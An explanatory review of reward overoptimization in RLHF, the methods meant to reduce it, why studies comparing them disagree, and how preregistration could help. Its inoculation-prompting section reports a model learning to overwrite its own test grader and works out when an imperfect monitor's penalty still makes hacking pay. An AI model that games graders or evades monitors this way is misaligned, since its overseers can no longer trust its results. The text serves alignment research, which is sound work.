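# Preregistered comparisons and adversarial collaborations for testing alignment training methods

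## Reward overoptimization and the methods meant to reduce it

In a preregistered comparison of training methods, researchers record their hypotheses, design and analysis plan, with a time stamp, before they see any results. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together, and each side states beforehand what it expects. Both practices might help with a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers train language models to give answers that people prefer, commonly by using a reward model, which is a second model trained on preference data to score the language model's answers. The scores contain errors, and a language model trained hard enough to raise its score can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers have proposed many mitigations, which are training methods intended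 to prevent or reduce this problem, but published comparisons of them have produced conflicting results.

### Training against a learned score

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate written demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train the reward model, which typically starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*).

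The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which Sun and van der Schaar (2025) set out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Developers train the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to people's actual choices. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. People's choices are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human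 annotators at 60 to 75%.

The finished reward model is commonly used in one of two ways, reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the language model (called the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the weights. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at n = 64, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still misjudge the answers in that top 1%.

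Researchers measure how far either method has moved the model by its KL divergence from the starting model. For each answer that the optimized model gives, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, and then they average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At 4 nats a typical answer has become about 55 times more probable than it was. Best-of-n has a formula for this,

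KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and it grows slowly: 1,000 answers per prompt amount to about 6 nats, and 60,000 to about 10.

### Gold reward and proxy reward

To find out whether a higher score still means a better answer, an experimenter would have to ask people again and again as optimization proceeds, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a machine in the people's place. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, treated its score as the truth, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. On 90,000 of these pairs they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. The large model's score is the gold reward. The small model's score is the proxy reward, and it is the only one that training or selection maximizes. (Whether a gold reward model is a valid measure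 of quality is a separate question.)

As optimization went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Reward overoptimization is the later phase, when further gains in proxy reward lower the gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give higher scores to answers just for being longer, and the policy drifts toward answers far longer than anyone wants.

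They found that two simple curves fit the gold reward R. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(a − b d);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b log d).

The constant a determines the early gain, and b determines how fast errors reduce it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.5d, so the gold reward peaks at d = 2.

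| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers per prompt (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

At d = 4 all the benefit is gone, and the chosen answers are no better than a single random one. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly after its peak, which is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5 (again invented), the gold reward reaches a maximum of 1.36 when d is about 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at about 55 nats.

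In the real fits, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner.

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and later ran the experiment out to n = 60,000. This made it an advance prediction, the kind of evidence preregistration is meant to protect. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others, and it cannot hold near the start of optimization, where it implies an infinite slope. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, because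 reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain. The same problem may arise when comparing two mitigations that change the policy in different ways.

Overoptimization does not always appear. Gui and colleagues replaced the gold reward with a check of whether the answer was correct, and reused public collections of answers to mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. Declines with growing n were rare, and all occurred in code generation. But those collections hold 32 answers per prompt. In the invented example above, the peak comes at 147, so a pool of 32 would show only improvement. Gui and colleagues also caution against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool size.

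### How much reward the preference data can support

Gao and his co-authors varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Write M for the number of comparisons, K for the KL budget (the largest divergence that the developer allows), σ for the spread of gold reward among possible answers, and p for the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in gold reward over the starting model is then at most

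σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Up to constants, achievable reward grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

Each limit has an intuitive reason. Using a KL budget of K nats is roughly like picking the best of exp(K) random answers, and when quality follows a bell curve, the best of many draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The data impose a similar limit. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others, so even a perfect learner can only find the best of those 2M. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Collecting more data also helps little, as going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the cost of labelling by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%.

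Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into up to 300,000 comparisons, and tested the resulting reward models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. With noise-free labels, the square-root-log curve explained 97 to 99% of the variance in peak gold reward. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, it explained about 95 to 96%. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, growth in proportion to M explained only 57% of the variance. Growth in proportion to log M explained 99.0%, compared with 99.2% for the square-root-log curve, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, the square-root-log curve did fit significantly better.

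The law describes the best attainable result rather than the result of a given training run. Aouad and colleagues picked the value of n at which the gold reward peaked, which a developer cannot do without a gold reward. They also did not train a policy. Instead they used best-of-n and "tilting", which reweights a fixed pool of answers toward the high scores as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. The mitigations below exist largely because developers have to guess where the peak is in a real run.

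### The mitigations

The most widely used mitigation is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. The policy maximizes the proxy reward minus β times its KL divergence from that model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually spread the penalty over the tokens of an answer and add the reward model's score at the end. With β = 0.1, an answer whose log-probability has risen by 4 nats must score 0.4 points higher to offset the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes the penalty for restraining the policy without correcting the reward model, and notes that some recent large-scale training of reasoning models omits it. Developers can also lower β during training or periodically reset the reference model to a more recent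 policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests both. A comparison against a KL penalty is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how β and the reference model change during training.

**Early stopping.** The developer ends training before the gold reward declines, or goes back to a checkpoint from before the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping. It halted the policy at a smaller divergence and did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to hyperparameters. Without a gold reward to watch, it is hard to know when to stop. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) stop when the training reward levels off. Miao and colleagues monitor the share of answers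 whose internal representation lies far outside the range typical of the starting model.

**Reward model ensembles.** Several reward models score each answer, on the assumption that they will not all make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's randomness, and combined the scores by three rules: the mean, the minimum ("worst-case optimization"), and the mean minus λ times the variance ("uncertainty-weighted optimization"). Suppose the five give a bad answer the scores 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.8, and all give a good answer 1.5. Under the mean, the bad answer scores higher, 1.8 to 1.5. It scores only 0.9 under the minimum and 0.67 under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, so the good answer scores higher under both. None of the three rules corrects an error that every member shares. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward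 Hacking* (2026) notes that members from different pretraining runs do better than members that share a pretrained model, but that some failures remain common to all. Theory has also offered little guidance on which rule to use or how to set λ, a gap that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) tries to close.

**Weight averaging.** An ensemble of five needs five models to score every answer. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes several reward models and averages each weight across them to make one model. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. The method relies on the observation, stated in the abstract, that models fine-tuned from the same pretraining are linearly connected, so a network on the straight line between two of them still works well.

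**Bounded reward shaping** leaves the reward model unchanged and passes its score through a fixed, bounded function before the policy trains on it. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, then apply the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and 6 gives 0.998, so going from 6 to 10 adds almost nothing to the reward. This leaves the policy little incentive to pursue extreme scores, where Fu and colleagues expect exploitation. The bound also stabilizes the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future reward, which learns poorly when rewards vary widely.

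**Information-bottleneck reward models.** These models, beginning with *InfoRM* (2024), compress each answer into an internal code before scoring it. Miao and colleagues train the code to keep as much information as possible about which answer people preferred and as little else about the text as possible, so that features irrelevant to preference drop out. If a feature such as length tracks the preference labels, it helps predict them, and the compression removes it only when the penalty for keeping it outweighs its predictive value. Answers that exploited the reward model tended to be outliers in this code, so Miao and colleagues add a second penalty during policy training, based on the distance between an answer's code and the cluster of codes for the starting model's answers.

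**Constrained optimization** trains the policy to reach a target proxy reward but does not reward it for exceeding that target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of this method, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. The experimenter first does a set of runs that maximize the proxy reward with no KL penalty, tracking the gold reward to find the proxy score beyond which the gold reward declines. A second training run then raises the proxy reward to that score while keeping the policy close to the starting model. A Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training, balances these two aims. Unlike most alternatives, the method requires a gold reward before it can start.

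**Pessimistic direct preference optimization.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. Sun and van der Schaar explain that the reward can be recovered from the probabilities of the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Limited data can still mislead the policy about answers that the pairs do not cover. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) derives a pessimistic variant by finding the best policy against an adversarially chosen reward model. In practice, this variant adds the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss to the preference loss, which pulls the policy back toward known answers.

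DPO and its variants have no separate reward model whose scores could be plotted against a gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) instead used GPT-4 to judge the answers and plotted the win rate against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The curve d(a − b log d) fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The data show that methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize, but they don't settle which of these two formulas describes the overoptimization.

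## Why published comparisons of these methods disagree

Papers on the same mitigation often reach different conclusions, usually from experiments that differed in many ways at once. Three examples are the disputes over reward model ensembles, the KL penalty, and inoculation prompting, a method that tells a model during training that exploiting a flaw in the reward is acceptable. In some cases the researchers disagree about the same quantity, and in others they measured different things.

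### Reward model ensembles

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles combined by a cautious rule "practically" eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Two months later, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce but don't eliminate reward hacking, the broader term for scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They knew of the earlier paper and called their own results more negative.

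Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using models from the open Pythia family and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With proxies of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the gold reward never declined under the minimum rule or the variance rule, but it declined under the mean when the labels were noisy. The final gold reward was higher under all three rules than with a single reward model, by about 30% without noise and up to about 75% with it. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced the decline but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

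Eisenstein and colleagues instead used human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and about answers from a chat assistant. A third task rewarded summaries for agreeing with their source. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretraining run.

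Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. With the largest reward models and best-of-n selection, the chosen Reddit summary beat the starting model's summary 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and often with ensembles that shared pretraining. With separately pretrained ensembles, it happened only when the reward models were the smallest size.

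The researchers then looked for habits the ensembles had failed to prevent. The share of chat answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. In the third task, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. All members of the ensemble gave these habits high scores, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalize.

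| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Gold reward model, 0% or 25% flipped | Human preferences; factual-consistency labels for one task |
| Reward models | Pythia, 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters | T5, 220 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Pretraining of ensemble members | Shared | Shared or separate |
| Judge | The gold model that labelled the data | A larger T5 trained on the same data; PaLM-2-Large, which had not seen it |
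| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 (8.4 nats) | 32 or 64 (2.5 or 3.2 nats) |
| Reinforcement learning curve | Measurements during a run | A separate run, trained roughly to convergence, for each KL penalty |

Two of these differences cannot explain the conflict, because they should have made ensembles look worse in Coste and colleagues' results. Their best-of-n search used a much larger n, which gave overoptimization more opportunity to appear. The members of their ensembles also shared pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found such ensembles less reliable.

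The source of the labels is a more plausible explanation. Human preferences can systematically favour long answers or lists, whereas random flips add errors without favouring either. People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and the reward models extended that preference to summaries far longer than any in the data. In an experiment that uses a gold reward model to define quality, favouring long answers would not count as an error if the gold model also favoured them. Correcting for length alone may not solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

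The choice of judge also affects the results. When Eisenstein and colleagues rescored their reinforcement learning policies with PaLM-2-Large, they found more reward hacking than they had with a T5 judge. The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and probably shared some of their errors.

The two papers also differ on how best to combine scores. Coste and colleagues found that the minimum and variance rules beat the mean under label noise. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences, with the mean usually best or close to it and the minimum worse overall. Label noise may explain this, since cautious rules like the minimum and variance rules help most when the reward models disagree. Arbitrary offsets in the scores could also matter, because the Bradley–Terry formula allows each reward model to add any constant to all its scores for a given prompt. Suppose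 model A scores two answers 1 and 2, while model B scores them 2 and 1.5. The minimum rule compares 1 with 1.5 and picks the second answer. If B's scores are all 3 points lower, the minimum rule compares −1 with −1.5 and picks the first. The mean picks the second answer both times. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that keeps the constants near zero. Coste and colleagues describe ordinary training without such a term, which would, if anything, have put their cautious rules at a disadvantage.

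The two papers agree more than their abstracts suggest. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models and that some overoptimization can remain in reinforcement learning. They differ on whether an ensemble plus a small KL penalty is enough to prevent it. Neither study compared gold-model labels with human labels while holding everything else fixed, so neither can show that the labels caused the difference.

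Later work has partly replicated the favourable result. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used another model family, OPT, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With ordinary PPO, gold reward again rose and then fell. An ensemble with one shared network and three scoring layers avoided much of the fall and reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models, with less compute. This replication also used a gold reward model, so it doesn't answer the question about human preferences. Research has since moved toward more varied ensembles that need less compute, according to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025).

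### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more than early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

Later papers report more benefit from the penalty. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels and a single reward model, a coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but substantially reduced final performance. With a cautious ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. When Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the policy won more comparisons against the starting model, even though its proxy reward fell.

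These findings can all be true, because the researchers scored the penalty in different ways. On the invented reinforcement learning curve from the previous section, an unpenalized run might end at 55 nats, where the gold reward has fallen back to zero, while a penalty might hold a second run at the peak, 7.4 nats. The penalty then raises the final gold reward from 0 to 1.36, but it makes no difference when the runs are compared at equal KL divergence, because both follow the same curve. A developer could have obtained the same 1.36 by stopping the first run early, at 7.4 nats.

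Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, while Coste and colleagues and Fu and colleagues emphasized results late in training. The performance lost with the 0.2 coefficient also fits the early-stopping account, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline may stop the policy before it reaches the peak. Eisenstein and colleagues regard the penalty and better reward models as complementary. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, and a better reward model raises the reward available at each distance. A study would contradict Gao and colleagues only if it showed that a penalized policy earns more gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same KL divergence.

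Such a test needs carefully chosen settings, since Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO hyperparameters. Apart from any KL penalty, PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why. Papers can also differ in how they estimate KL divergence, the quantity on the horizontal axis. For PPO, Coste and colleagues used half the average squared log-ratio between new and old probabilities. For a whole answer with a log-ratio of 4, the usual estimate contributes 4 nats and theirs contributes 8.

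### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies when the reward has a loophole, such as a programming test that a model can bypass. During training, the developer adds an instruction that presents the exploit as wanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before using the model. The developer hopes the model will associate the exploit with the instruction and not exploit loopholes without it.

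*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from a project in the MATS research training programme, compares this method with several others on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model trained on 992 medium and hard programming problems. A function called run_tests() graded each solution, but the model could replace it by writing its own version. The prompt named the function without mentioning this loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack the grader in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps with no intervention, it hacked the grader in about 79% of answers to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still wrote its own grader. The experimenters varied the function's name in the test problems to check that the model had not just memorized it.

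The other interventions used a monitor to flag hacked solutions. A penalty lowered the reward for flagged solutions, while screening excluded them from the training update. The experimenters tried a perfect monitor, the same monitor with artificial errors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a language model judge. They trained each combination with three random seeds.

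With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. Imperfect monitors gave erratic results. A penalty based on the probe, which was about 80% accurate during training, prevented hacking in all three runs. With a monitor artificially degraded to 90% accuracy, the model learned to hack in one run, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

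The failed run shows how much one setting can matter. A correct solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and any solution the monitor flagged lost 3 points. A hack that the monitor caught therefore earned 0.5 points, and one it missed earned 3.5. With a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, the average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. An honest but wrong solution earned 0.5, so training still favoured hacking. A penalty of 4 points would have reduced the average for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from honest solutions that the monitor flagged by mistake.

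Inoculation prompting offered modest and unreliable protection. Models from some runs rarely hacked once the experimenters removed the instruction, but models from other runs had learned the hack almost completely. The wording that protected best also reduced programming performance most. With three runs per wording, it is hard to tell whether a prompt was better or its runs were lucky. A method that fails in a third of runs on average would still succeed in all three about 30% of the time ((2/3)³ ≈ 0.30).

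The benchmark's significance tests do not remove this uncertainty. For each problem, the experimenters averaged the scores of 30 answers, ten from each of the three trained models, and compared these averages across problems. The tests can show whether a difference would hold on other problems with the same trained models, but not whether it would hold in a fourth training run.

Anthropic reported a more favourable result in late 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al.), which studied whether a model that learns to hack its programming tests also begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. According to *Steering RL Training*, training a larger model with inoculation prompts reduced this misaligned generalization. But that work did not examine whether the model still hacked tests after the prompt was removed, or how its programming performance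 changed. The Qwen3-4B benchmark measured both, but not misaligned generalization. The two results are compatible because a model could keep hacking tests and still behave well elsewhere.

An earlier study by Anthropic fellows is closer to a direct comparison because it did find less reward hacking. But it used supervised fine-tuning on a different Qwen model, and its results also varied greatly between prompts. The benchmark paper therefore states that its results do not contradict the earlier study.

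### How newer methods chose their rivals

How successful a new method appears depends on which other methods it is compared with. Fu and colleagues compared their bounded reward, Preference As Reward (PAR), with seven alternatives: weight averaging, a reward model with a separate output for length, a reward model trained to avoid large scores, and four other ways of rescaling or clipping the reward. They did not include constrained optimization or an ensemble that scores answers jointly.

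Several decisions could have affected the ranking. Fu and colleagues tried other bounded functions and recommended the logistic one based on the results. They tuned hyperparameters so that the proxy reward would keep rising, which may favour settings in which an unprotected policy overoptimizes. They used a KL coefficient of 0.005 in the main comparison, which may have made the ordinary PPO baseline weaker than necessary, because the policy had done better at 0.1 than at 0.01 in their own experiment. PAR ranked first when they scored every method after one epoch (a full pass through the training prompts), but not when they scored each method at its best checkpoint. In the abstract, they claim a lead of at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, but in their results after one epoch, PAR led the next-best method by 4.4 points, or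 3.8 after a correction for answer length.

The choice of training algorithm can even determine whether reward hacking occurs. Fu and colleagues saw none when they replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread. This cancels any linear rescaling, such as changing every reward r to 2r + 5, so methods that do only that have no effect under GRPO. PAR is not a linear rescaling, so it can have an effect, but its advantage under GRPO was slight.

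Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and keeps training a small part of the reward model as the policy changes. They compared R2M with four reinforcement learning algorithms, a reward model with extra training, and two partial versions of R2M. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, adding R2M to GRPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6%. On Reddit summaries, adding it to RLOO, which like GRPO compares answers within a group, raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

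The main results do not compare R2M with an ensemble or reward shaping, so these gains do not show that it prevents overoptimization better than either would. Huang and colleagues discuss ensembles only as earlier work. It is also unclear how much overoptimization there was to prevent. GRPO and RLOO both improved substantially on the starting model without R2M, and Fu and colleagues had seen no reward hacking with GRPO. The gains may instead come from R2M providing a better reward. The main tables give one number per method and no variation across seeds. Some settings also differed between tasks, including the reward model's learning rate, which was twice as high for dialogue as for summaries.

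*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers DPO and its variants. These methods restrain the policy with a loss term that resembles a KL penalty. The resemblance is close only while the policy stays near the starting model, because the answers in the preference pairs came from that model rather than the current policy. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. For each answer in a pair, they divide its current probability by its original probability, then multiply the two ratios. If one answer has become twice as probable and the other three times as probable, the pair gets a weight of 6. A cap prevents a few pairs from dominating.

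One paper reports that its method performs better than ordinary DPO and other methods with added regularization. It reduces overoptimization most clearly when regularization is weak, so the comparison depends on the regularization strength β, and a developer who already uses strong regularization may gain less. Developers also have to choose a cap on the method's correction. A low cap makes training more stable but weakens the correction. The theory behind the method doesn't determine β or the cap.

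### Choices that could change the result

The papers disclose many of the choices below, and most of these choices have a reasonable justification. But any of them could change a comparison's outcome, and researchers who make them after seeing results may unintentionally favour a method.

- Which models to use, how large they should be, and which to leave out. Gao and colleagues excluded two very small reward models that performed near chance and did not fit the trend.
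- Where the preference labels come from, how much noise they contain, and which examples to remove. Fu and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback example in which either answer contained the string "confidence".
- Which rival methods to include, and which version of each. Fu and colleagues built their weight-averaged reward model from five models with different learning rates as well as different seeds.
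- Which training algorithm to use, and therefore whether overoptimization appears at all.
- How long to train. Coste and colleagues gave PPO 3,000 steps in most experiments and 6,000 with their largest reward models, because those policies changed more slowly.
- Which checkpoint to score, and whether to compare methods at equal training time or equal KL divergence.
- How to set the KL penalty. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues picked the coefficient with the best final performance for each method.
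- How to set a method's own parameters, such as the variance weight in an ensemble, the size of a monitor's penalty or the wording of an inoculation prompt.
- Who or what judges the answers, and whether the judge learned from the same data as the reward model.
- Which outcome counts as success, such as gold reward, hacking rate, programming performance or behaviour in unrelated situations.
- How many seeds to run, and for which experiments. Coste and colleagues averaged three PPO seeds in their main comparison and used one elsewhere, citing low variance.
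- Whether a significance test treats prompts or training runs as the independent observations.

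## Preregistration and registered reports in medicine and psychology

If each of the twelve choices listed above had only two options, researchers could run the same comparison in 4,096 different ways. Medical researchers and psychologists have faced the same problem, and many now commit publicly to one version of a study before they know the results.

### What researchers commit to

A preregistration is a time-stamped plan that researchers file before they see the results. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) adds that the plan should be public, held by a third party, and ideally filed before any data are collected. Psychologists mostly use two websites, the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted. Usually nobody reviews the plan, and no journal commits to publishing the study. Researchers decide how much detail to include, and *On "Confirmatory" Methodological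 Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) notes that plans range from a basic design to a complete protocol.

The plan divides the analyses in the finished paper into confirmatory ones, which the researchers fixed before they saw the results, and exploratory ones, which they chose afterwards. A deviation is any departure from the plan, and many deviations are harmless. In one study that Claesen and colleagues examined, the researchers planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and disclosed it. Rubin (2025) objects that neither statistics nor the philosophy of science has an agreed formal definition of the confirmatory–exploratory distinction. The definition used here concerns only timing, so classifying a result as confirmatory or exploratory doesn't establish whether it is true.

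A registered report adds peer review in two stages. At stage 1, the authors send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they do the study. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better control while such changes are still easy to make. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the finished paper whatever the results if the authors follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors can then make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval. At stage 2, they submit the results and discussion. Reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions, but they cannot revisit the design or reject the paper because the results are disappointing. Authors may add exploratory analyses if they label them.

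In medicine, trial registration is the older practice. A 1997 US law led to the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. It now holds over half a million entries, compared with more than 100,000 public registrations on OSF, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). Trial registries require investigators to list their outcomes at the start, including the primary outcome, the one measurement that will decide the main question. An entry can still leave much of the statistical analysis unspecified.

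| | What researchers submit | Who reviews it | What they get in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Purpose, design, eligibility rules and outcomes | The registry, not a journal | Compliance with the law and with major journals' rules |
| Preregistration | Hypotheses, design and analysis plan | Usually nobody | At some journals, a badge on the paper |
| Registered report | The full plan, with the reasons for the study | A journal's editor and reviewers | In-principle acceptance |

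Machine-learning researchers already use open code and held-out test sets, two safeguards that are easy to confuse with preregistration and registered reports. Open code lets other people rerun the analysis in a paper, but it doesn't show which analyses the researchers tried and dropped. A held-out test set is data excluded from training, so the model cannot score well by memorizing it. Researchers can still evaluate twenty versions of a method on that test set and report the best one, or choose the measure of success after seeing the scores.

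### The case for committing in advance

The argument for these practices rests on four claims:

- Analysts have many defensible choices.
- When they make those choices after seeing results, they tend to favour the answer they hoped for.
- A dated plan lets readers detect such choices.
- Review before the results are known removes the reward for positive findings.

Few dispute that researchers have many choices to make when they design and analyze a study. Claesen and colleagues list how many participants to include, how to treat outliers, how to transform the data and which variables to control for, each of which has several reasonable answers. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, cites research from 2018 in which many analysts got varying results from the same dataset. This freedom quickly raises the risk of false positives. If a treatment does nothing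 and a team tests ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

It is harder to observe whether researchers use this freedom in their own favour, because they seldom publish the analyses they discard. Trial registers provide some evidence. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, summarize a 2015 review of 27 studies that compared registered outcomes with published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies also examined how discrepancies affected statistical significance, and found that they favoured a significant result in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate, because they often could not see every outcome the investigators had measured.

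None of this requires dishonesty. An analyst may check the data for errors after a surprising result but not after an expected one. A researcher may also come to believe they predicted the result all along, which psychologists call HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

Journals and authors favor positive findings. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites evidence that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. In-principle acceptance is meant to remove the incentive to get positive results. Preregistration alone leaves that incentive in place because journals can still reject studies with null results and authors can still decide not to submit them.

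### Heart trials before and after 2000

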